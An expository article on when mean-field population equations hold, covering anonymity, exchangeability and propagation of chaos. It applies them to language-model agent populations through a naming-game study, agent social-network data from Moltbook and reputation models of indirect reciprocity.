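# Anonymity and exchangeability in population models, and AI agents that track particular others

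## Population equations and what they assume about individuals

A population equation describes a large group of interacting individuals by the share in each state and gives the rate at which those shares change. Physicists call it a mean-field equation, and chemists call it a rate equation. A familiar example is the epidemic model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Dawson (2017) counts it among the classical models of population dynamics in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*. The model tracks the numbers of susceptible people (S), infectious people (I) and people who have left the epidemic, but not who infected whom. New infections occur at the rate βSI, where β measures how easily the disease passes.

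Researchers now apply the same method to AI agents, programs whose actions are chosen by a large language model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had language-model agents play a simple coordination game in groups of many sizes. Above a critical population size, their simulations converged to the deterministic predictions of a mean-field analysis. So the method can work for such agents, but whether it works for a given population depends on how the agents treat one another. An agent that remembers who cheated it, or tries to predict one particular rival, responds to something the shares leave out.

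### From meetings between agents to an equation for shares

Each of N agents is in state A (it uses a new convention) or state B (it uses the old one). Each agent in A contacts others at rate β, each time picking one of the other N − 1 agents at random. If the agent it picks is in B, that agent switches to A. Each agent in A also returns to B at rate γ, without any contact. Let x be the expected share of agents in A.

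Agent 1 converts agent 2 at rate β/(N − 1), provided that agent 1 is in A and agent 2 is in B. Write q for the probability of that combination, and suppose that q is the same for any two agents. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and each conversion raises the share by 1/N, so the conversions add up to βq:

dx/dt = βq − γx

This is exact, but it is not yet a population equation, because q concerns two agents jointly and the shares do not determine it. The modeller gets rid of q by putting the product of the two shares in its place:

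dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

Now only x appears on the right, so one can solve the equation. If β is larger than γ, the share of A settles at 1 − γ/β, which is one half when β = 2 and γ = 1. The same substitution gives the product SI in the epidemic model and the terms xᵢxⱼ in models with more than two states.

The error in the substitution is C, the covariance between the two agents' states, which equals the probability that both are in A minus x². The exact value of q is therefore x(1 − x) − C. If agents in A tend to meet other agents in A, C is positive for the agents who meet, and the equation overstates how often a contact can convert anyone. The equation is a good approximation when C is negligible, and the conditions below are all attempts to specify when this holds.

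The substitution is older than Kermack and McKendrick's model. In the kinetic theory of gases that Clausius, Maxwell and Boltzmann developed, it was called the *Stoßzahlansatz*. Diez (2023), in *Introduction to Propagation of Chaos and Mean-Field Systems*, gives it as the theory's fundamental assumption that the velocities of two colliding particles are uncorrelated. The assumption covers only pairs that collide, not every pair in the vessel. This difference hardly matters in a well-mixed gas, but it matters a good deal once agents can choose or keep their partners.

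### Homogeneity and anonymity

The *empirical distribution* gives the share of agents in each state at a given moment. In the example, it is one number, the share in A. It stays the same if two agents swap names. Ayi and Pouradier Duteil (2024), in *Large-population limits of non-exchangeable particle systems*, describe the step from individual trajectories to this distribution as an irreversible loss of information, since nobody can recover the labels from it. The loss does no harm as long as the agents don't use the labels.

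The clearest statement of what this requires comes from the theory of mean field games, which approximates a game among very many players by a game with infinitely many. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, names two structural assumptions. *Homogeneity* means that all players have the same form of dynamics and the same form of cost: the functions that govern a player do not depend on the player's index, though they may depend on its state. *Anonymity* means that a player interacts with the others only through the empirical distribution. One can put anonymity as a symmetry. Let b be the function that gives the direction in which a player's state x drifts when the player takes action a and the others are in states y₁, y₂ and y₃. Under anonymity,

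b(x, a, y₁, y₂, y₃) = b(x, a, y₃, y₁, y₂)

and likewise for every other reordering of the y's. The costs have to obey the same symmetry. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, draw the practical consequence that a model of this kind does not need to retain a player's identity as part of its state.

Anonymity and homogeneity can each hold without the other. In the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, which Ayi and Pouradier Duteil discuss, each oscillator has its own frequency and all the others pull on it with equal weight, so the population is anonymous but not homogeneous. If instead every agent follows the rule "do to each partner what that partner last did to me", the population is homogeneous but not anonymous, because an agent must know which partner it is facing to follow the rule.

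Lack of homogeneity is usually the easier problem to repair. A modeller can include an oscillator's frequency in its state, so that all oscillators follow one law. There are also multi-population models for several kinds of agent and major-minor models for populations with one unusually influential agent. Including everything an agent remembers about the others in its state does not work, because the number of possible states grows too quickly with the population. An agent that keeps one bit about each of 999 others has 2⁹⁹⁹ possible memories. A thousand agents leave almost all of these states empty, so the share of agents in each state no longer averages over many agents. A population equation needs a list of states that stays fixed, or at least small, as the number of agents grows, and whether the agents are anonymous should be judged relative to such a list.

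### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, calls random variables X₁, …, X_N *exchangeable* if their joint distribution stays the same under every permutation of the indices. For agents, this means that "agent 1 is in A and agent 2 is in B" is exactly as probable as "agent 57 is in A and agent 3 is in B", and so on for every larger combination. Ayi and Pouradier Duteil instead call a system exchangeable when relabeling the particles doesn't change the dynamics. This is a condition on the rules of motion, and it comes close to combining homogeneity and anonymity. From here on, "exchangeable" refers to the symmetry of the joint distribution.

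Independent agents with identical laws are exchangeable, but so are many dependent ones, and in 1931 de Finetti found out what all of them have in common. Code state A as 1 and state B as 0. If an infinite sequence of such variables is exchangeable, there is a probability measure μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for any k agents and any pattern of states with m ones in it,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₖ = xₖ) = ∫ pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ dμ(p)

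The agents behave as if someone drew a number p once from μ, and each agent then tossed its own coin with probability p of landing on A. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) notes that the converse also holds and that μ is unique.

Kirsch's proof also shows that p is the long-run share of agents in A. The expected k-th power of the share of ones among the first N agents is an average of terms E[Xᵢ·Xⱼ·…], one for each way of picking k indices out of N. Picks that repeat an index become a vanishing fraction as N grows, and by exchangeability all the other terms equal E[X₁·X₂·…·Xₖ]. Every moment of the share therefore converges, so its distribution converges too, and the limit is μ.

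This only partly supports the population equation, because exchangeable agents are independent once the share p is known, but not necessarily otherwise. When p is unknown, the formula gives the covariance C of any two agents as the variance of p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4. For example, if a single coin toss decides for everybody, the agents are perfectly exchangeable and the expected share of A is one half, but every actual population is at 0% or 100%. C is zero when the share is not random, meaning that μ puts all its weight on one value of p.

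Models often include a milder version of the single coin. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, use the term common noise for random shocks that reach all agents at once, such as a change in the intensity of attacks on a computer network. Common noise keeps agents correlated even in an infinite population. The method still works because the agents are asymptotically independent given the history of the shocks. The modeller then uses an equation for the shares that has a random input.

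Real populations are finite, and de Finetti's theorem can fail for them. Two agents who always choose differently, with a fair coin deciding which of them gets A, are exchangeable. But they are never both in A, which forces p to be 0, and never both in B, which forces p to be 1. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) notes that such failures are easy to find, and that for large populations the representation still holds approximately for the first k agents. Diaconis and Freedman bounded the error of this approximation, and *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) restates their result. If n exchangeable agents can each be in one of c states, the joint law of any k of them is within 2ck/n of a mixture of independent laws, in total variation distance. For two agents out of 1,000, with two states each, the bound is 0.008, so the probability of any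 event that concerns only these two agents differs by at most 0.008 from its value under the mixture.

### Propagation of chaos and the influence of one agent

Agents that start out independent do not stay independent once they interact. *Propagation of chaos* is the result that saves the population equation from this. "Chaos" is Kac's word for asymptotic independence: fix a number k of agents, let N grow, and their joint law approaches a product of k single-agent laws. *Random many-particle systems* (2011) writes Kac's definition as

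lim fₖ(v₁, …, vₖ) = lim f₁(v₁) · … · lim f₁(vₖ), as N → ∞

where fₖ is the joint density of k particles. Chaos *propagates* if, whenever this holds at the start, it also holds at later times. Kac proved it for a model of a gas with random collisions, and according to *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* McKean then brought the idea to interacting diffusions. By now, Chaintron and Diez (2022), in *Propagation of chaos*, write, it is a central notion in many areas of applied mathematics.

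Asymptotic independence and a predictable share are two sides of one fact. In the two-state example with exchangeable agents, the variance of the share of A is

x(1 − x)/N + (1 − 1/N)·C

As N grows, the x(1 − x)/N term vanishes and only C remains, so the share follows a deterministic path if and only if C tends to zero. *Quantitative uniform propagation of chaos for Maxwell molecules* (2015) gives the general form, in which propagation of chaos is equivalent to the empirical distribution converging, at each time, to the solution of the limiting equation.

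C tends to zero even though agents influence each other all the time, because each agent's influence on any other is small. In the basic model of Ayi and Pouradier Duteil, the velocity of a particle is an average over all particles, (1/N)·Σφ(xᵢ, xⱼ), so each particle's contribution has weight 1/N. The convention example has the same structure. Within a period T, an agent that stays in A contacts one given other agent with a probability of about βT/N, which is 1% for β = 2, T = 5 and N = 1,000. Agent 1 can also influence agent 2 indirectly, by converting agent 3, who then converts agent 2. A route through one particular intermediary has a probability of order 1/N², but there are N − 2 possible intermediaries, so the combined probability is again of order 1/N. Longer chains add up in the same way, with a factor that grows with T.

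Because of that factor, a population large enough for a forecast over ten rounds may be too small for one over a thousand, even though the correlation over any fixed period goes to zero as the population grows. Dawson also warns that randomness matters near a critical point, which in this example means β barely above γ, even though the equation looks well behaved there.

A single agent's influence on the share is also distinct from the noise in the share as a whole. If 1,000 independent agents each choose A with probability one half, the share of A has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, while one agent switching its choice moves the share by 0.1 points. The noise shrinks like 1/√N, the rate Carmona and Laurière give for the average of a fixed bounded quantity over conditionally independent agents.

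A single agent can have a large effect on the population even in an anonymous model. Suppose every agent adopts A if more than half of the population is in A, and B otherwise. This rule uses only the empirical distribution. But when exactly 500 of 1,000 agents are in A, one more agent switching to A makes everyone adopt A next instead of B. The limit theorem of Carmona and Laurière excludes such cases because it requires an agent's next state to depend continuously on the distribution of the population. They also list weak coupling, the small influence of any single agent on the rest, as an assumption of the method alongside exchangeability, though they think symmetry partly implies it.

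When agents pursue goals, a player whose influence is too small to noticeably move the population can take the population's path as given and choose the best response to it. Laurière explains that, under suitable conditions, if all N players use the equilibrium strategy of the game with infinitely many players, none of them can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε goes to zero as N grows. This result does not cover a player whose deviation provokes others to respond to that player in particular.

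### Exchangeable agents that are not anonymous

Exchangeability is a property of the joint distribution of the agents' states, while anonymity is a property of how the agents interact. Neither implies the other, so exchangeable states don't show that the interaction is anonymous.

Suppose 1,000 agents pair up at random for life, and each pair shares one choice between A and B. A random 250 of the 500 pairs hold A, so half of the agents are on each option. From these shares, the population equation calculates that partners agree 50% of the time, adding 0.5 × 0.5 for both being in A to the same for both being in B, but they actually agree 100% of the time because each pair shares one choice.

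The joint law is exchangeable because the pairing was random and every label had the same chance of any given partner or choice. The pairs also cannot be inferred from the choices alone. The 500 agents in A are a uniformly random half of the population, as they would be if 500 A's and 500 B's had been assigned at random without regard to partnership. In either case, agents 1 and 2 agree with probability 499/999, just under one half, so asymptotic independence holds too. Homogeneity also holds, since every agent follows the rule "do as my partner does". Only anonymity fails, because each agent responds to one particular other agent, and the pairs that interact are not the pairs that are almost independent.

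The same error appears in the dynamics. Suppose convention A spreads by contact at rate β as before, but agents never drop back and each contacts only its partner. The population equation becomes dx/dt = βx(1 − x). Starting from one half, its solution passes 95% at about time 3/β and approaches 100%. In the actual population, the share stays at one half because no agent in A ever contacts an agent in B. The forecast is wrong by the same amount even with a million agents in permanent pairs.

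A permanent partner has an influence of 1, whereas mean-field theory requires each individual's influence to be 1/N. Ayi and Pouradier Duteil write systems with unequal influences by attaching a weight wᵢⱼ to each pair of particles inside the sum (1/N)·Σwᵢⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ). For permanent pairs, wᵢⱼ is N for the partner and 0 for everyone else. They argue that the classical mean-field equation cannot capture the dynamics when labels enter through such weights. A modeller who knows about the pairs can instead treat each pair as the unit and count the shares of pairs in AA, AB and BB, because the pairs do not affect one another. To know about the pairs, the modeller needs the table of who is whose partner, and tables of relations have symmetries of their own.

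Anonymity without exchangeability causes much less trouble. Suppose that agents 1 to 500 start in A, agents 501 to 1,000 start in B, and every agent responds only to the shares in A and B. The joint law is not exchangeable, since agent 1 is certain to start in A and agent 501 is not, but the population equation still works. Ayi and Pouradier Duteil give a stability estimate for standard deterministic interactions that bounds the error at a later time by a constant times the error in the initial distribution. The estimate places no condition on which agent starts where. If a proof does need exchangeability, the modeller can randomly shuffle the agents' labels before the start.

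That last remedy is also why exchangeability is weak evidence. Shuffling the labels makes any population exchangeable, even one full of feuds and friendships, without changing how the agents behave. Whether a population equation applies to a group of AI agents depends on what the agents respond to.

### Which condition each mechanism threatens

Most of the ways agents respond to particular others involve *identity tracking*, in which an agent keeps information about particular others and acts on it when dealing with them. The information may come from the agent's own past dealings with them (partner memory) or from a shared or personal opinion of their conduct (reputation). Agents may use it to penalize one offender (targeted punishment) or to model the beliefs, aims or learning of one identified agent (targeted theory of mind). A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions,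 and it can cause problems even when everyone outside it responds only to shares.

| Mechanism | Condition under threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partner memory | Anonymity, and independence between agents who meet | The same act gets a different answer depending on who did it, and repeated dealings tie partners' states together |
| Reputation | Anonymity, unless a reputation that all agents share becomes part of each agent's state | Agents respond to the record of one agent; with personal opinions, the record also differs from observer to observer |
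| Targeted punishment | Anonymity, and the 1/N limit on influence | One agent's deviation changes how others treat that agent, however large the population |
| Targeted theory of mind | Anonymity, and the 1/N limit on influence | The modelled agent weighs far more in the modeller's decision than a typical member does |
| Coalitions | Asymptotic independence; also exchangeability if membership goes with fixed labels | Members move together, and a block that holds a fixed share of the population does not lose influence as N grows |

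## Language-model agents with and without a record of whom they met

Partner memory affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a record of who did what and meets one of those agents again. The most thoroughly worked-out population equation for language-model agents comes from an experiment without such records. Flint and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in August 2026, let their agents remember words but not partners. Their results show how well an equation can perform under these conditions, and their game is simple enough to work out what would change if partners had names.

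### A naming game with nameless partners

The agents play a naming game, a standard model of how a group without a leader settles on a word. At each step a program draws two of the N agents at random, and each of the two picks one of two words without knowing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what its partner picked. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, but in most cases all the agents end up using the same word.

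An agent remembers its last five encounters (H = 5), and for each one it stores its own word and its partner's word. The points follow from these. One encounter therefore has four possible contents. Agents start with empty memories, so the shorter memories count as well, and the number of possible memory states is

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

There are few enough possible memories to query a language model about each one, and Flint and colleagues did so for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They turned each memory into a text prompt and read the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. From the logits for the two allowed words, they computed q(i), the probability that an agent with memory i picks the first word. The table of all these probabilities is the agent's *policy*. Using this table, they could simulate very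 large populations without calling the model at every encounter.

Flint and colleagues also checked the shortcut for Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters by comparing the table with 1,000 freely generated answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The population equation tracks the share xₖ of agents whose memory is in state k:

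dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents from state k, because every encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The double sum adds up all the ways of arriving in k, including from k itself. An encounter has four possible outcomes, which together determine Pₖ(i, j). With probability q(i)q(j), both agents pick the first word, and the agent with memory i drops its oldest entry and adds "first word, first word". With probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), it adds "first word, second word" instead, and the other two outcomes follow the same pattern. The product xᵢxⱼ comes from the usual independence assumption, applied here to memories.

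The game satisfies the conditions for this equation by construction. All agents in a population run on the same model and share one policy, so they are homogeneous. Any two agents are equally likely to meet. The wording of the prompt, which Flint and colleagues print in full in the 2025 preprint, makes the agents anonymous to one another. It describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent has to choose Player 1's action. It doesn't mention a population. The five choices in the agent's memory may come from five different partners, but the prompt attributes them all to Player 2.

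An agent in this game cannot single out a partner because it cannot tell that it has more than one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether the models would ignore a partner's identity if they knew it. If anything, the prompt encourages the model to treat the history as the record of one particular opponent.

### What group size changes

For GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues report how often the group settled on "African", the word that the dynamics favour. These are shares of the runs that reached consensus:

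| Number of agents | Share of runs that settled on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Above a critical population size, every run that reaches consensus ends on the same word. This size is two agents for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen (QwQ-32B) with "Black" and "White". The same qualitative pattern appears with other memory lengths and payoffs, and in a variant where agents add a short justification to each choice.

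The equation explains the pattern. It has two obvious resting points, one where every agent's memory contains only the first word and one where every agent's memory contains only the second. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the consensus on the favoured word is stable or both are. In the preprint's calculations for GPT-4o, both are stable for all eleven word pairs. When both are stable, the one the population reaches depends on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a given resting point is called its *basin of attraction*. In the equation, a population that starts with empty memories reaches consensus on the favoured word.

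A small group can stray from this path by chance. If each agent's first pick is close to a coin toss, the share of one word among the first picks has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points for 3 agents, 16 points for 10 and 1.6 points for 1,000. A large early swing can carry the group into the other basin. Such swings are rare in a large population, but because a second stable consensus exists, a committed minority of agents who never change their word might still push it into the other basin.

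A population can settle on a different word from the one a single agent prefers. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models have nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi-4 settle on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his". An older version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, can only amplify that preference. The reversals occur because a language model's choice varies with what it remembers. Predicting these reversals requires including the memory in the agent's state, which is feasible here because there are only 1,365 states.

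The equation also explains some of the failures to agree. Large Llama populations don't reach consensus on the pair "less" and "more", for which both resting points are unstable.

Flint and colleagues name structured networks and populations that mix different models as open extensions. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the measured policies, favoured words and critical sizes may not hold for models deployed in late 2026. The equation has the same form for any model, as long as the agents have no names for their partners.

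### Adding names to the memory

Suppose that each remembered encounter also includes the partner's name, as in "you picked F and agent 17 picked J". In a group of 24, an encounter then has 4 × 23 = 92 possible contents instead of 4. The number of memory states becomes

1 + 92 + 92² + 92³ + 92⁴ + 92⁵ ≈ 6.7 billion

At any moment, 24 agents can occupy at most 24 of them.

A larger population makes this worse. With N agents, one encounter has 4(N − 1) possible contents, so the number of states grows as N⁵. At N = 1,000 it is about 10¹⁸. In the nameless game, doubling the population doubles the average number of agents per state, so the shares become less noisy as N grows. With names, it multiplies the number of states by about 32, so the average number of agents per state falls by a factor of 16. The shares therefore do not converge as N grows, and there is no limit for an equation in these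 states to describe.

Names would also let agents choose a word according to their partner. An agent that remembers agent 17 picking J has a good reason to pick J with agent 17 next time, whatever the rest of the group does. If everyone plays like this and partners meet often, each of the 276 pairs in a group of 24 can settle on its own word. Every agent then earns 100 points at almost every encounter without a common convention. The nameless equation would still predict consensus, even though the agents would have no reason to reach it. The experiment with nameless partners cannot show whether language models would play this way.

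### How often agents meet again

The count of 6.7 billion states exaggerates the problem, because most of these states differ in ways that rarely affect a choice. An agent that meets agent 17 can draw on its memory of agent 17 only if agent 17 was among its last five partners. Under random matching, each earlier partner was agent 17 with probability 1/(N − 1). The chance that the current partner appears in a memory of H encounters is therefore

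1 − (1 − 1/(N − 1))ᴴ

For H = 5, an agent remembers something about the other party in about 20% of encounters at N = 24 and 0.5% at N = 1,000. Names can therefore have little influence in the larger group, unless the agents tell one another about third parties.

In a very large population, almost every memory contains five different names, and the new partner's name is almost never among them. The names then provide no usable information about the current partner, so the modeller can drop them. The resulting equation has the same form and the same 1,365 states as the nameless one, but the values of q might change. Five different players who all picked J are better evidence of a common convention than one player who picked J five times, and a language model may respond differently to the two histories. The modeller would have to measure the policy again with a prompt that presents the partners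 as different players.

Repeated meetings also affect the nameless game. When two agents meet, each stores the same two words, so their memories are correlated for a while. The product xᵢxⱼ treats their memories as independent, which does no harm if the two are unlikely to meet again before the shared entry drops out of their memories. In a group of 24, about one encounter in five is with a recent partner, so the independence assumption is doubtful.

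Five encounters is a very short memory, though. An agent that keeps notes in a file can retain hundreds of encounters, and the formula gives quite different values for such an agent:

| Encounters remembered | 24 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

The chance that an agent meets a partner it remembers depends on the ratio of its memory H to the population size N. If H grows in proportion to N, that chance does not go to zero as N grows, so a large population does not guarantee anonymity.

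The memory of an agent that never forgets grows with each encounter, so how good the approximation is depends on how long the population has been running. In a group of 1,000, most encounters are repeats once each agent has had roughly 700. This may be too late to matter for a quick process. In the naming game, the typical time to consensus grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group until the group reaches its critical size, and then levels off. A large group with perfect memory would probably agree on a word before most agents had met twice. A market or a long-running collaboration has no such early end point, so the same memory would matter there.

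### What partner choice changes

Random matching keeps repeat encounters rare in a large population, but agents that choose their own contacts can return to the same partners however large the population is. Suppose an agent contacts one of its five remembered partners with probability r and a random agent otherwise. Its next contact is then a remembered partner with probability at least r. With r = 1/2, this probability is about 50% whether the group has 1,000 members or a million. If the five remembered partners are all different, each receives about 10% of the agent's next contacts, compared with 0.1% for any given member of a group of 1,000 under random matching. A partner's influence therefore no longer shrinks like 1/N. This is a milder version of the case of permanent pairs, where the population equation failed completely.

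Language-model agents sometimes narrow their contacts in this way. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents into a closed world with a public feed, direct messages and group workspaces. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory notes. The agents had no task and decided whether to communicate, with whom and where. The experimenters ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions.

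In all ten runs, almost all agents were in contact with others during the first hours, but after 65 hours the connected core consisted of only a few pairs. Alisch and colleagues followed each pair hour by hour. A pair that was talking fell silent in the next hour with probability 0.565, and a silent pair resumed contact with probability only 0.014. A small minority of pairs reached seven consecutive hours of contact, and these continued into the next hour with probability 0.814, 58 times the rate at which silent pairs resumed. Some of the gap may reflect differences in how active the agents were, but we would have no reason to expect anything like it under random matching. Direct messages were also highly reciprocal, at 0.82.

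If the probability of 0.814 applies again each hour, an established pair stays in contact for about five more hours on average. A modeller would have to treat such pairs as units that form and dissolve.

Across ten runs of the same world, some pairs of agents formed lasting ties unusually often. Compared with a null model that preserved how many lasting partners each agent had, 1.9 times as many pairs recurred in four or more runs, and 2.7 times as many in five or more. So the agents' personas made certain pairings more likely. If the agents were exchangeable, every pair would have the same chance of forming a lasting tie, and relabelling the agents would not change the joint law of the ties. Here it would.

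Sorting agents into types would not easily fix this, because the information that matters arises between two agents when they meet. The emotions and traits that two agents expressed at first contact modestly predicted whether the pair lasted, but similarity of personality did not. Pairs whose expressed emotions were aligned and unusually strong became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the average rate, and for expressed traits the figure was 1.30.

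Alisch and colleagues caution that the narrowing may be specific to worlds without goals, and they expect broader networks where agents share a task or need many partners. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air kept more connections and more lasting partners than those in the main runs, and the recurrence of particular pairs appeared only in the main configuration. The experiment used about 50 agents throughout, so it cannot show whether an agent in a population of 5,000 would still devote most of its contacts to a few partners. If it would, a larger population would not make the equation more accurate.

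Agents can also choose partners by reputation, as in the RepuNet simulations, where they cut ties with agents they think badly of.

### Repeated ties on Moltbook

The largest body of data from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. AI agents configured by human owners write the posts and comments. The agents can choose whom to answer, and their usernames persist, so they could form lasting ties, but most studies find that mutual exchange is rare.

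*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 19.7% of links from one agent to another were reciprocated in the first three and a half days. Holtz cites 30% to 70% for some human networks. The median agent replied to one other agent, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports reciprocity of 3.3% over 40 days, or 18,855 mutual pairs, each counted in both directions, out of 1,151,825 directed links. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the author of the post never commented.

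The 3.3% may be too low because the site's interface did not return complete comment threads. The main crawl missed some of the replies to replies, where two agents would answer each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues recrawled 7,243 busy posts in full to reduce the gap. Turnover also limits how many ties can last. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the end of the crawl.

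The pattern does not seem to have been a start-up effect. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared 17.7 million Moltbook comments, collected up to the end of July 2026, with six months of Reddit from 2008. One-way, broadcast-like exchanges dominated on Moltbook, while Reddit had more reciprocal exchanges and chains of replies. Moltbook's commenters had opportunities to meet again, since they wrote about 390 comments each on average, compared with about 62 on early Reddit.

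Whether a 19.7% share of mutual links is low depends on the baseline, which for a population equation is uniform mixing rather than human behaviour. In the network that Holtz studied, 0.2% of all possible links existed, so if agents had replied to one another uniformly at random, about 0.2% of links would have been mutual. The observed share is about 100 times higher. This difference could reflect partner choice, but it could also reflect unequal activity, because very active agents who reply to very visible ones will often form mutual links by chance.

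Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, separated the two explanations. They randomly rewired the network while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links the same. The real network had fewer reciprocal patterns among groups of three agents than the rewired ones. Unequal activity therefore seems more than enough to explain the mutual links. A modeller could handle much of this inequality by sorting agents into classes by activity and visibility, the usual remedy when a population is not homogeneous. Uniform mixing without such classes would describe the network poorly, because the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

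Reciprocity is also an imperfect measure of repeated contact. An agent can return to the same partner a hundred times without getting an answer, while two agents count as a mutual pair after one comment each. Hou and Ji counted the replies from each agent to each other agent, and the counts range over several orders of magnitude, so some agents evidently return to the same target many times, though perhaps only in one direction.

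There is also some evidence of mutual ties. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,338 comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. Posts with comments that explicitly asked the author for a reply were more likely to involve pairs who had repeated contact in both directions. This is an association in a sample of busy threads, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are on the site. The labeling of reply requests also depended heavily on the method, since keyword matching found them under 76.4% of posts, while the two methods that used a language model found them under 12.7% and 15.6%.

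The difference between Moltbook and the closed world of 50 agents may come largely from how agents come into contact. In the closed world, each agent had a queue of notifications, private messages and a memory it maintained itself. On Moltbook, a typical agent wakes every 30 minutes, downloads a checklist from the site and works through its feed, so the feed largely determines whom it meets. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no persistent memory across sessions, whereas Di Ciocco and colleagues point out that outsiders generally don't know what memory systems the owners have installed.

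Low reciprocity on Moltbook is weak evidence about what language models would do with better memory or a different routine. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored soft guidance, such as the advice to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit checklist step. If the site added a step for answering whoever had replied to them, repeated ties might become common even with the same underlying models.

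## Public and private reputations in population equations

In a large population with random matching, an agent rarely meets a partner it remembers meeting, but it can still treat a partner as an individual if it has seen or heard how that partner treated others. Researchers study this in the *donation game*. A donor meets a recipient and either helps, which lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or refuses, which changes neither payoff. Partners and roles change from round to round, so the recipient will probably never return the favour. Helping can still benefit the donor through *indirect reciprocity*, in which an agent that helps earns a good reputation and third parties then help it. The standard strategy in these models is the *discriminator*, which helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one.

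### Four rules for judging a donor

An observer who sees a donation gives the donor a new reputation, good or bad, according to an *assessment rule*. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analyse the four rules below in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022). Under all four, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. The rules differ only in how they judge donors who help or refuse a bad recipient.

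Image scoring ignores who the recipient was:

| Image scoring | Recipient good | Recipient bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | good |
| Donor refuses | bad | bad |

Under simple standing, a donor can do no wrong to a bad recipient:

| Simple standing | Recipient good | Recipient bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | good |
| Donor refuses | bad | good |

Under shunning, any dealings with a bad recipient make the donor bad:

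| Shunning | Recipient good | Recipient bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | bad |
| Donor refuses | bad | bad |

Stern judging requires the donor to refuse bad recipients:

| Stern judging | Recipient good | Recipient bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | good | bad |
| Donor refuses | bad | good |

### A public reputation is one more label

A reputation is public if all agents hold the same opinion of any given agent. A marketplace that shows everyone the same rating for each seller comes close to this.

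Suppose that every agent is a discriminator, that nobody slips up when acting, and that each judgement comes out wrong with probability e. Measure time so that each agent is the donor once per unit of time on average, and let h be the share of agents with a good reputation. Under stern judging, a discriminator always does what the rule asks, so its new reputation is good with probability 1 − e:

dh/dt = (1 − e) − h

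The share settles at 1 − e. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad itself, so apart from errors a donor comes out good only if its recipient was good:

dh/dt = (1 − e)h + e(1 − h) − h

Here the share settles at one half. Both equations are *closed*: they contain no unknown except h.

The same approach works for a mixture of strategies. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, combine discriminators with agents who always help and agents who always refuse. An agent's state is now the pair (strategy, reputation), which makes six states whether the population has a hundred members or a million. Under stern judging, for example, the share h_R of good reputations among those who always refuse follows

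dh_R/dt = eh + (1 − e)(1 − h) − h_R

because their refusals earn approval only when the recipient is bad. Morsky and colleagues prove that reputations converge to a unique stable equilibrium under all four rules.

The model remains anonymous because the reputation is part of the agent's own state. If two agents with the same strategy and reputation swapped names, nobody would treat either of them differently. The epidemic model is likewise anonymous, even though the outcome of a contact depends on whether the other person is infectious.

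Because there are so few states, researchers can compare many rules. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy and an assessment rule, all with public reputations. The combinations that were both highly stable and highly cooperative formed a cluster of 1,024. In each, agents in good standing help good partners and refuse bad ones, and the rule gives a good reputation to exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes. Discriminators with stern judging belong to this cluster.

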